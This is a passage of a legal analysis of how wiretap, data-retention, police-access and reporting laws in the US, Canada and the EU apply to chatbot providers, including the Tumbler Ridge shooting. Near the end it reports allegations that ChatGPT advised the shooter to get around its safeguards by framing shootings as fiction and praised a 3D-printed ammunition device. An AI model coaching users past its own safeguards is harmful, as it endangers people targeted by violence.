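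European police want interception duties extended to more services. In 2024 an EU expert group recommended that messaging services face the same interception duties as phone companies. In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap on law enforcement access to data. The Commission promised to work on making interception orders effective across borders by 2027, and to produce a separate technology roadmap on encryption in 2026 that would look for ways to reach encrypted data without undermining cybersecurity. The June 2025 roadmap treats AI mainly as a tool to help police sort through seized data.

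The roadmap does not require chatbot providers to build interception systems. If EU lawmakers later extend the interception duty, they will have to either list the communications services it covers, which would probably leave chatbots out, or use a definition as broad as Canada's.

### Is the provider an eavesdropper?

A chatbot provider may itself be intercepting conversations, as well as helping others do so. The Wiretap Act defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, and a chatbot provider acquires the contents of every prompt, even if no human reads it. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim that Google had intercepted emails by scanning them with software to target advertisements.

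The provider's main defence is the party exception. Under federal law, a party to a conversation may record it without telling the other person, unless it does so to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Google carries email to somebody else, whereas a chatbot company receives the user's prompt itself, so the company, not the chatbot, would be the legal party to the conversation. Most providers also rely on consent, because their terms and privacy policies describe the recording.

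The provider's legal position is weaker in group chats, because there it delivers one person's words to another. Federal law requires only one party's consent, so the terms that users accepted may be enough.

California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter. Section 632 forbids anyone, including a party, to record a confidential communication unless everyone consents. But a typed chat with a chatbot is seldom confidential in the statutory sense. In 2010 a California appeals court held that a man's messages in an internet chat were not confidential, partly because people know that a computer can save such messages. Most chatbots also show users a list of their old conversations. A claimant would have a better case over a spoken conversation with a chatbot, since speech does not obviously leave a record.

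Section 631 forbids reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties, or helping someone else to do it. Courts exempt the parties themselves, so the risk is greatest when one company talks to the customer and another supplies the AI, as with the estate agent's assistant. Someone who types a question into that assistant may believe that only the estate agent will see it. Claimants can ask for $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, which explains why there are so many of these suits.

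Federal judges in California disagree about how to classify a company that supplies software for recording website visits. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), one judge treated the software as the website's own tool, much like a tape recorder. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another asked whether the supplier was capable of using the recordings for its own purposes. If it was, it looked more like an eavesdropper.

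*Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025) applied the second approach to AI. People who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Home Depot sued Google because its software had transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the staff. Google's terms barred it from training its models on the calls unless the business customer allowed it. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case because she thought Google's ability to use the calls was enough at that stage.

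The facts of *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (August 2025) are closer to those of a chatbot conversation. A customer phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza, and another company's AI assistant took the order, along with her name, address and card details. A judge of the same court let the main claims go ahead because the customer had plausibly alleged that the assistant's maker used such calls to improve its own products. The judge did so even though the maker might have seemed an obvious party to the conversation, since its assistant held one side of it.

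If other courts follow these rulings, a model developer could be an eavesdropper when its system answers a question on an estate agent's website, but would be a party to the conversation when it answers the same question in its own app. The company receives the same words either way, so the difference must be what the customer knew, because someone who opens ChatGPT has chosen to talk to OpenAI. A notice naming the AI supplier before the chat begins would remove most of the risk of being treated as an eavesdropper.

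The words "in transit" are still an obstacle for claimants. In July 2025, in *Gutierrez v. Converse*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim about a shoe company's chat window because there was no evidence that Salesforce, which supplied the window, had read any messages in transit. A language model has to process the text, so an AI supplier can't make quite the same argument, but it can argue that its model reads the message only after it has arrived. In October 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, who called the statute's language "a total mess," accepted a similar point about Meta's tracking software on the website of an eating disorder clinic.

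The advertising companies that *Tracking Conversations* found on chatbot sites have a weaker claim to be parties to the conversation. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook did not become a party to users' communications with other websites merely because its code on those sites secretly sent it copies of users' requests. If code on a chatbot site secretly sent an advertiser the text of a prompt, the advertiser could be liable for intercepting it, and in California the chatbot provider could be liable for helping.

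### A message to a machine in Canada and Europe

Canada's Criminal Code makes it an offence to intercept a "private communication." Section 183 defines this as a communication that the sender can reasonably expect will not be intercepted by anyone "other than the person intended by the originator to receive it." This wording presupposes a human recipient, but a chatbot user may not intend any person to receive the message.

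If no person was meant to receive the prompt, a court could decide that it is not a private communication. Police would then not need a wiretap authorisation to capture prompts as they were sent, though the Charter of Rights would still protect users against unreasonable searches. It would be odd for wiretap law to protect people less when they confide in a chatbot than when they text a friend.

The better reading is that the user intends the company to receive the prompt. The Code's definition of "person" includes organisations, and people know that some company runs the service. On that reading, the prompt is private with respect to the police, a hacker or the user's internet provider, but the chatbot provider isn't intercepting it. Canadian law also lets someone record with the consent of either the sender or the intended recipient, so the provider could rely on its own consent. An unannounced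 AI supplier behind the estate agent's website would probably face less legal risk in Canada than in California, because the estate agent's consent would be enough.

The classification also affects how the police can get a provider's own copies of messages. In *R. v. TELUS* (2013), the police had obtained a general warrant requiring a phone company to hand over a customer's future text messages every day for two weeks. Telus already briefly stored copies of customers' texts, so the police argued that they were only collecting records. The Supreme Court of Canada held that they needed a wiretap authorisation, which is harder to get. Chatbot providers also routinely store messages, so an order for each day's new prompts would look much like the one in *TELUS*, but the comparison holds only if prompts are private communications.

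The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to forbid "listening, tapping, storage" and other interception of communications by anyone but the users, unless the users consent. It protects what travels over public communications services, so the internet company that carries a prompt is not allowed to read it. The directive is less clear about the chatbot provider that receives the prompt, because it defines a user as a natural person. Read literally, the ban might cover a company that saves its own correspondence. The directive allows some recording of business communications as evidence, which suggests that its drafters saw this problem. But it would be odd to call the addressee of a message an interceptor, and regulators have generally dealt with a provider's stored chats under the GDPR.

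A separate rule in the directive applies whoever the parties are. A company needs consent to store information on a user's device or read it from there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. This exception would normally cover remembering that the user has logged in, but it would not cover an advertising tracker in the chat window.

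## What conversation records must be kept, and who can obtain them?

A wiretap captures only what the user types after it starts. When the police hear about the plan for Saturday, the threat is already in the provider's log, along with the invented arson charge, the account name and the time of each message. Whether the log still exists depends on what the law requires the provider to keep and what the provider chooses to keep. The provider's legal classification strongly affects who can read it.

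### Two definitions from 1986

The American rules come from the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect messages held by computer companies. It covers electronic communication services, which give users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications," and remote computing services, which offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. *Neither a Customer Nor a Subscriber Be* (Gleicher, 2009) explains that in 1986 these were, in practice, email and data processing. The Act doesn't regulate a company that fits neither definition.

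A company that fits one of the categories in the Stored Communications Act generally may not disclose the text of its users' messages unless an exception applies. The police need a subpoena to get a user's name, payment details and login times, and a court order to get most other metadata. The Act sometimes lets them get message text with less than a warrant, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and large providers have insisted on one since.

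Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that chatbot companies fit one or both definitions and that prompts and replies are protected content, even when a machine answers. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that what a browser sends to a website is an electronic communication, even though a computer receives it. Panelists quoted in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought that many chatbots are probably both kinds of service.

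A prompt does seem to be a communication, but that doesn't make its recipient a communication service. In 2005 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by passengers of JetBlue, which had given their records to a contractor working on a study for the Army. JetBlue received messages through its website, but it sold flights, and the judge held that it was neither an electronic communication service nor a remote computing service. A chatbot provider also receives its users' messages, but exchanging messages is all it sells. Its group chats clearly fit the definition of a communication service.

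The computing definition fits chatbots better. The user sends in text, and the provider's machines process it and return a result. The Act also protects material "created by means of computer processing of communications received" from a customer, which describes a chatbot's reply fairly well. The Act, a 1986 statute about rented computers, therefore fits machine-written text better than Section 230 does.

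However, the protection for computing services covers content only if the provider holds it "solely" to provide storage or processing and has no authority to look at it for other services. Many companies train their models on consumers' chats unless the user opts out, so the protection may not cover those chats.

In a California case, Adrian Pina, who was accused of murdering his brother, subpoenaed Snap and Meta for the brother's social media messages to support a claim of self-defence. The companies replied that the Act forbade them to comply. In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not apply to either company, because both could use their customers' content for their own business purposes.

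Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, object that no other court has ruled this way and that almost anything a commercial service does could count as a business purpose. They warn that the theory would let a company that scans email for malware sell the contents to a data broker without breaking the Act. The digital rights group EFF also urged the California Supreme Court to take the case and reverse the ruling, and the court agreed to hear it. Pell and Salgado have the better reading of what Congress was trying to do. But if the theory survives, it would apply more clearly to chatbots than to Snap, since training a model on chats is a plainer use of content than scanning it for malware. The Act might then not protect a teenager using the free version of a chatbot, though it would still protect an insurance company that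 pays for one under a contract forbidding training.

Another weakness is that the Act lets a communication service disclose a message with the consent of its intended recipient. A provider defending a wiretap claim would argue that it is the intended recipient of its users' prompts. If so, it could perhaps consent to its own disclosure and hand over the prompts as it liked. No court seems to have addressed this, and a judge might well refuse to treat one company as both recipient and custodian. Still, the provider's argument leaves users with less protection under the Act.

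People who use a chatbot without an account may also have less protection. Gleicher points out that much of the Act covers only information about a "subscriber" or "customer," and doubts that an unregistered visitor to a free website is either.

If a court decided that a chatbot provider was neither kind of service, the Act would not stop the provider from sharing the conversation about the neighbour, and the police could try to get it with a subpoena. The user would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they voluntarily give a bank, but in *Carpenter* (2018) it refused to apply that rule to months of phone location data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), no federal court appeared to have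 decided by May whether chatbot histories are more like the bank records or the location data.

The Supreme Court has since decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about "geofence" warrants, which police use to get a company's data on every phone that was near a crime. Best Lawyers interprets the decision to mean that people don't give up their privacy just by sharing data with a company to use its service, and thinks the reasoning, though not the holding, extends to chat logs. If so, a chatbot provider's legal classification would matter less for police searches. It would still determine whether the provider may volunteer a log or give it to a private litigant, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government.

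### Warrants for chats

Prosecutors in Maine obtained the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data in September 2025. Agents investigating several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material knew the administrator only by a username. The administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the exchanges, which were unrelated to the crime. In one, the administrator asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant described the account by this prompt and its reply, and ordered OpenAI to supply the user's name, login history and internet addresses for April 2025.

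The warrant started with words and sought the person who had written them. Pfefferkorn thinks that a company able to find one account by its prompt could also list every account that had entered some other prompt, although OpenAI's policy is to require demands that clearly identify the account. Suppose the police found a printout of the plan for Saturday with no name on it. A warrant for whoever wrote it would probably identify one person, but a warrant for everyone who had asked a chatbot about the neighbour's street would also cover estate agents and people looking for a plumber.

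In another case, the FBI already knew its suspect. It used a warrant to get the prompts a man allegedly used to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. The warrant is under seal, so the legal authority behind it isn't public. The Maine application cited the Stored Communications Act, but it listed the provisions for both kinds of service without specifying which applied. Pfefferkorn takes the citation as a sign that the government accepts that the Act applies, but acknowledges that the agent may simply have reused a form.

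So far, practice is developing faster than the law. OpenAI's policy is to release conversations only for a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's refers more loosely to a subpoena, court order or warrant. Damien Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, expects many more warrants for chatbot conversations (Winston & Strawn, *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence*, 2025). Police sometimes don't need the provider. In one vandalism case, the suspect gave them the passcode to a phone, and they found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

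### The New York Times and the deleted chats

No American statute generally requires chatbot providers to keep users' conversations, although a separate rule covers material connected with child-abuse reports. While seeking a warrant, the government can ask a company covered by the Stored Communications Act to keep its existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once. Otherwise the company may delete them. Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer geofence warrants, which by then made up more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States.

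For some months in 2025, a court order in a copyright suit barred OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT's output logs. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted to use the logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and they worried that users who had asked it for paywalled articles would delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

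OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely. The order exempted business customers on the Enterprise plan, university customers and developers whose contracts provided for no retention. One user tried to intervene and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Judge Wang rejected that description because a private company was keeping its own data for a lawsuit. The trial judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. Judge Wang was right that no police force was collecting the chats, but police can seek a warrant for chats that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted.

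The duty ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue saving chats from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged.

The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from the two years to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and turn over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99 percent were irrelevant. On November 7, 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She refused to reconsider in December, and Judge Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. Stein rejected OpenAI's comparison to a case about wiretapped phone calls because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

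This is again the argument that the provider is itself a recipient of the messages, and here it worked against the users. The rulings were based mostly on relevance and privacy, and did not settle which of the 1986 definitions OpenAI meets. Removing names also protects some people less than others. The software could delete the neighbour's name and street from the sample, but a local who read about the quarrel over the fence might still guess who the neighbour was.

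### Six months of metadata in Canada

Canada's Bill C-22, which has passed the Senate with amendments but is not yet law, would create the retention power that the United States lacks. Cabinet could make regulations requiring core providers to keep categories of metadata for up to six months, and a minister could order a single company to do the same. The House of Commons public safety committee's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026) shows that MPs added the six-month limit and a condition that cabinet be satisfied that each category is "essential" to effective investigations.

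The bill forbids regulations that would make a company retain web browsing history, social media activities, or anything revealing the content of information sent over the service. It defines content as "the substance, meaning or purpose." A log of prompts and replies is content on any sensible reading, so the government could not order a chatbot provider to keep one. The minister's orders may contain only what a regulation could contain, so the same limit applies to them.

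The provider could, however, be required to keep the account name, the internet address, the device, and the time and length of each exchange. Some other records are harder to classify. The bar covers information that *would reveal* content, so it should cover a title that ChatGPT gives a conversation, such as "Dispute with neighbour". It should also cover a safety filter's note that a message concerned violence, and a list of the pages the chatbot opened to answer a question. It should probably cover the name of a custom chatbot built to help people through a divorce too, though a regulator might treat that like the name of an app.

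The main fight in the Senate was over data that companies don't currently collect. Senator Colin Deacon proposed limiting retention to metadata that a provider already collects. Geist reports that the national security committee voted this down and that a motion to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 tie. The government objected that useful information, such as the signals between a phone and a cell tower, can pass through a company's systems without the company ever collecting it for business purposes. RCMP Assistant Commissioner Richard Burchill told the committee that every electronic service provider has metadata "going through your systems." He added that if a provider said collecting it didn't suit its business model, that would be a problem for what the police wanted from the bill.

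Deacon tried again in the full Senate on December 2. Geist (2026) reports in *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate* that Dhillon, the bill's sponsor, suggested compromise wording, which Deacon accepted, but that Dhillon then opposed it after meeting with officials. The Senate defeated the amendment by 38 votes to 32, with four abstentions. Geist had asked senators to remove mandatory retention or cap it at 30 days, and notes that the earlier bill, C-2, had no retention requirement.

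The outcome matters most to chatbot services that try to know little about their users. If cabinet or the minister chose to include a company that lets people chat without an account and discards their internet addresses, that company would have to start collecting data in order to keep it. OpenAI already has account records and login times. For other providers, the rule adds less than it would for a phone company. Telephone metadata is valuable because it shows, in Dhillon's words, "who is communicating with whom," and a chatbot user is always communicating with the company. The text of the conversation is more revealing, and most providers already keep it voluntarily.

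### Names on suspicion

Part 1 of the bill would make it easier to find out who typed something, and would take effect 180 days after the bill became law. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Spencer* that police need legal authority to learn the name of the person linked to an internet address. The bill would let a judge order the production of subscriber information on "reasonable grounds to suspect" an offence. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026) describes this as a lower standard than the current requirement of reasonable grounds to *believe*.

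Geist (2026), in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, says the order reaches anyone who provides services to the public, not only phone and internet companies, and that Justice officials confirmed this could include a daycare. The title of another of his posts adds AI services to the list. The order would therefore cover a chatbot provider however the law otherwise classified it, as well as an estate agent with a chatbot on its website. By contrast, the bill's demands to confirm that someone is a customer, which need no judge, go only to telecommunications service providers. Geist wants the orders limited to these companies too. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I*, think a lawful access law is long overdue and describe Part 1 of the bill as covering services such as Signal, Gmail and WhatsApp as well as phone companies. Covering both makes some sense, because a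 threat sent through Gmail is no less serious than one made by telephone.

The order can demand subscriber information that "relates to any information, including transmission data, that is specified in the order." That wording seems to allow the specified information to be a sentence that someone typed to a chatbot, which its drafters may not have expected. If so, Canadian police could identify a user from a prompt, as the agents did in Maine, and would need only suspicion to do it. To read the rest of the conversation, they would still need an ordinary production order or a warrant, on the higher standard of reasonable grounds to believe. The Senate added a requirement for an annual report on the use of subscriber information orders, after a 7 to 6 vote in committee.

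Most large chatbot companies are American, so the bill also lets a judge authorise police to send a request to a foreign company that serves the public by means of telecommunication. The request can cover transmission data and subscriber information, but not the text of conversations. This matches the American statute, which lets companies give such records to foreign police but generally forbids them to hand over content. Pell and Salgado describe the ban as a "blocking statute." It has an exception for countries that have an agreement with Washington under the CLOUD Act of 2018. Without one, Canadian police have to ask the US Justice Department to get a warrant for them, which is slow. If a chatbot provider fell outside both 1986 definitions, the ban would not apply, and the provider could give the conversation directly to the RCMP.

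### Why Europe has no blanket retention

A 2006 European Union directive made phone and internet companies keep everyone's call and connection records for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The court objected that the directive covered everyone, including people with no connection to any crime, even though such records show where people live, where they go and whom they know. The directive also set no proper limits on which officials could see the records.

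The Court did not find that the directive had destroyed the essence of the right to privacy, partly because the directive did not cover the content of communications. A law that made chatbot providers keep everyone's conversations would therefore be harder to defend than the directive, which the Court struck down. In 2016 the Court applied similar reasoning to national laws. In 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, it extended the rule to national laws that make hosting companies keep everyone's personal data, so a government could not avoid the rule by classifying a chatbot as a host.

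The Court has also made exceptions. Governments may require general retention for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security, and may require targeted retention to fight serious crime. In April 2024, in a case about French action against online piracy, the Court allowed general retention of internet addresses even for lesser offences, as long as companies keep the addresses separate from other data that would expose people's private lives. That condition would be awkward for a chatbot provider, because its logs link an address to a conversation unless it deliberately separates them.

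No EU law currently imposes a general duty on chatbot providers to keep conversations or metadata. In its 2025 roadmap on access to data, the European Commission promised an impact assessment as a step towards new EU retention rules. Its consultation covered more than the phone and internet companies subject to the old data retention directive.

### Orders across borders, and the duty to delete

EU police can now get stored data from another member state much faster. Since August 18, 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let a judge or prosecutor in one country send an order straight to a provider's representative in another. The company has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order it to preserve particular data for 60 days, which can be extended. The regulation covers only data the company already has. Any prosecutor can order a company to identify a user,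 for any crime. For text and most traffic data, a judge must issue or approve the order, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

The regulation covers electronic communications services, companies that assign domain names and internet addresses, and online services that let users communicate with each other. An ordinary chatbot is none of these, although group chats may qualify. The regulation also covers services that store or otherwise process data for their users, if storage is "a defining component" of the service. The preamble excludes online lawyers, architects and accountants, who keep files only as a side effect of their work.

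Whether the regulation covers a chatbot can depend on whether storage is a defining component of the service, as it is for a cloud drive but not for an online accountant. People go to a chatbot for answers, as they go to an accountant for a tax return. But ChatGPT also keeps a searchable history that users reopen, and it draws on old chats to write new replies. Storage therefore looks like a defining component of ChatGPT, but less obviously so of a temporary chat or of the estate agent's assistant, which doesn't keep its conversations with visitors. A provider that wanted to stay outside the regulation would do best to store no conversations, but the industry has been moving towards storing more. If the regulation doesn't apply, the police must use the older and slower procedures for cooperation between member states.

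The GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it and gives people a right to have it erased. An exception applies when a legal obligation requires a company to keep the data, but the obligation must come from EU law or the national law of an EU country. Judge Wang's order came from a court in New York and covered European users' deleted chats, so it required OpenAI to keep data that Europeans had a right to have erased.

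The regulation also gives people a right to a copy of their own personal data, whoever typed it. A neighbour in Europe could therefore ask OpenAI for what it holds about them, including prompts a stranger wrote about them. The company would have to protect the user's privacy as well, and would probably resist handing over the full messages. It might also say that it couldn't tell which person with that name the messages were about.

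| Category | What the provider must keep | Authorisation needed to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| US: communication or computing service under the 1986 Act | Nothing in general; existing records for 90 days on a government request, renewable once | Subpoena for identity; court order for most other metadata; in practice, a warrant for text |
| US: neither kind of service | Nothing in general, unless a court orders preservation for a lawsuit | Possibly only a subpoena, unless the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant |
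| Canada, if C-22 becomes law: core provider, or any provider under a ministerial order | Specified metadata for up to six months, never content | Judge's order on reasonable suspicion for identity and transmission data; on reasonable belief for text |
| Canada, if C-22 becomes law: any other business serving the public | Nothing under the bill's retention power | The same orders |
| EU: communications service | No EU-wide duty; national law within the Court of Justice's limits | Judge for text and most traffic data; prosecutor or judge for identity |
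| EU: service with storage as a defining component | No EU-wide duty; particular data for 60 days or more on a preservation order | The same, sent directly across borders |
| EU: any other online service | No EU-wide duty | National law, and older cooperation procedures across borders |

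## Must a chatbot provider report dangerous or illegal conversations?

A warrant helps police only if they already suspect someone. The user who wrote about hurting the neighbour on Saturday may have told nobody but the chatbot, so the provider may be the only one able to warn anyone. Phone companies rarely have to decide whether to report a conversation because they don't listen to calls. A chatbot provider runs filters over its users' messages, and an employee may read the ones they flag.

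American and Canadian law mostly leave the provider to decide whether to call the police about a threat, although both require many online companies to report child sexual abuse material. EU law requires providers that count as hosts to report threats to life. Few people outside the industry paid attention to these rules until someone OpenAI had already banned committed a school shooting in Canada.

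### The account that OpenAI banned

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people, and killed herself.

In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's filters picked out Van Rootselaar's account because of apparent "gun violence activity and planning," as the plaintiffs allege in a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Employees discussed whether to alert the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), because it saw no credible or imminent planning. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI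 says it learned of that account only after the shooting, which is also when it first told the police about her.

The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but his denial leaves open what the investigators recommended.

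Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on February 24. A day later the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would change the law unless the company changed its practices very quickly, as Osman (2026) reported in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*. OpenAI promised to revise its rules on telling the police, set up contacts with Canadian forces, and get better at catching banned users who return. It said it would have reported Van Rootselaar under the new rules, according to Osman's *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (2026). Staff had read the same messages in June, so by OpenAI's own account, whether the police were told depended on a threshold the company had set for itself. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry"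 the company had not alerted the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how a conversation now reaches the police. Software looks for warning signs, trained staff read what it flags, and the more serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." It used nearly the same words to explain why it had not alerted the police about Van Rootselaar, but it now describes the test as flexible, so a user need not have named a target, a weapon and a time.

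OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or figures for any earlier quarter. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

### The lawsuits

Families of victims began suing in March 2026, and 30 more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in San Francisco on September 2. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. British Columbia sued on September 21, arguing that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

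OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental-health care, gun laws and schools, according to motions quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the company was in the United States when it decided not to call the police. OpenAI is also resisting an investigation in British Columbia. It has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the privacy commissioner's order for documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

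OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to tell anyone. A less redacted copy of that motion became public on December 7, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

### What American providers must report

Federal law imposes one firm reporting duty on online companies. Section 2258A of the criminal code requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a minor into sex. The largest providers risk a fine of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report.

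Congress did not require providers to search for child sexual abuse material, and it had a constitutional reason for caution. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was acting as part of the government, or as its agent, when it opened an email that AOL's filter had flagged. Opening the email was therefore a search under the Fourth Amendment. If the law made companies search their users' messages, courts might treat the companies as government agents too and throw out the evidence.

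The duty applies only to a "provider," defined as an electronic communication service or a remote computing service (Counsel Stack, *18 U.S.C. § 2258E (Definitions)*). Those are the two classes in the Stored Communications Act, so the doubt about whether a chatbot fits either one also applies to this duty. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, added to that doubt. OpenAI had argued that the Act was one reason to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed. Corley found that the company had shown neither that the Act applies to ChatGPT nor that OpenAI couldn't consent to the disclosure itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She was deciding only whether to seal court papers, so her finding does not settle the Act's scope. But if the Act turns out not to cover ChatGPT, the law that requires companies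 to report child abuse material may not bind the largest chatbot provider.

OpenAI does not act as if it were exempt from reporting. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026, about 700 a day. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that the company may send several reports about the same user or image, so the total is not a count of offenders.

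The American reporting duty applies more readily to a chatbot's images than to its text. Federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so a provider need not report a sexual story about a child that its model wrote. It would have to report a generated image that looks like a photograph of a real child. The company would then be reporting its customer for an image its own system made.

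Section 2258A does not cover the plan for Saturday. If the Stored Communications Act applies, it lets a provider disclose messages to a government agency when the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. The Act does not require the provider to do so, even when the police ask. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It received 28 in the following six months.

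This permission covers only American agencies, which may be why OpenAI went to the FBI in a Brazilian case that Rijo describes. The FBI then passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry.

### Is a chatbot company like a psychotherapist?

In the United States, people generally have no legal duty to warn a stranger about what someone else might do. The main exception comes from a California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone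 must take reasonable care to protect that person. Telling the police sometimes satisfies this duty.

OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's "special duty to warn," which it says arises when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person." That wording follows later California law. In 1980 the same court considered a young offender who had said he would kill some child in the neighbourhood, and did so after a county released him. It found that the county had no duty to warn because he had not said which child. It is debatable whether a school in a small town is specific enough, and the answer also depends on what Van Rootselaar typed in June 2025. The neighbour would have a better case, since the user gave a name, a street and a day.

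*Tarasoff* depends on a special relationship between therapist and patient. Plaintiffs can point out that people confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist, and that OpenAI has staff whose job is to assess how dangerous a user is. But a therapist knows each patient and owes them individual attention. ChatGPT is also open to nearly everyone, and when California's Supreme Court recognised a special relationship between universities and their students in 2018, it stressed that such duties are owed to a limited community and not to the public at large.

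The closest precedent involving a website also favours OpenAI. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man had used a discussion site to arrange to buy heroin, which turned out to contain fentanyl and killed him. The Ninth Circuit held that the site owed him no duty of care, because a website that neutrally passes on its users' words could not function under one. Section 230 also barred most of the suit, though it may not bar a claim for failing to warn. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the same court let a model bring such a claim against a networking site that allegedly knew two men were using it to find women to rape. Her claim did not treat the site as the publisher of anyone's posts, because she was not asking it to remove any.

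*Dyroff* is weaker support for a chatbot provider, because ChatGPT wrote half of the conversation. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction, and called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute." OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help.

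If the provider's own words made the danger worse, the claimant doesn't need to rely on *Tarasoff*. California law has long held people responsible for risks they create. In 1975 its Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had led two teenagers to race across Los Angeles and force another driver off the road. The neighbour could similarly argue that the provider's system invented the arson charge, that this enraged the user, and that the company then ignored the threat. A provider that merely stored someone else's messages would have a much better claim to be a bystander.

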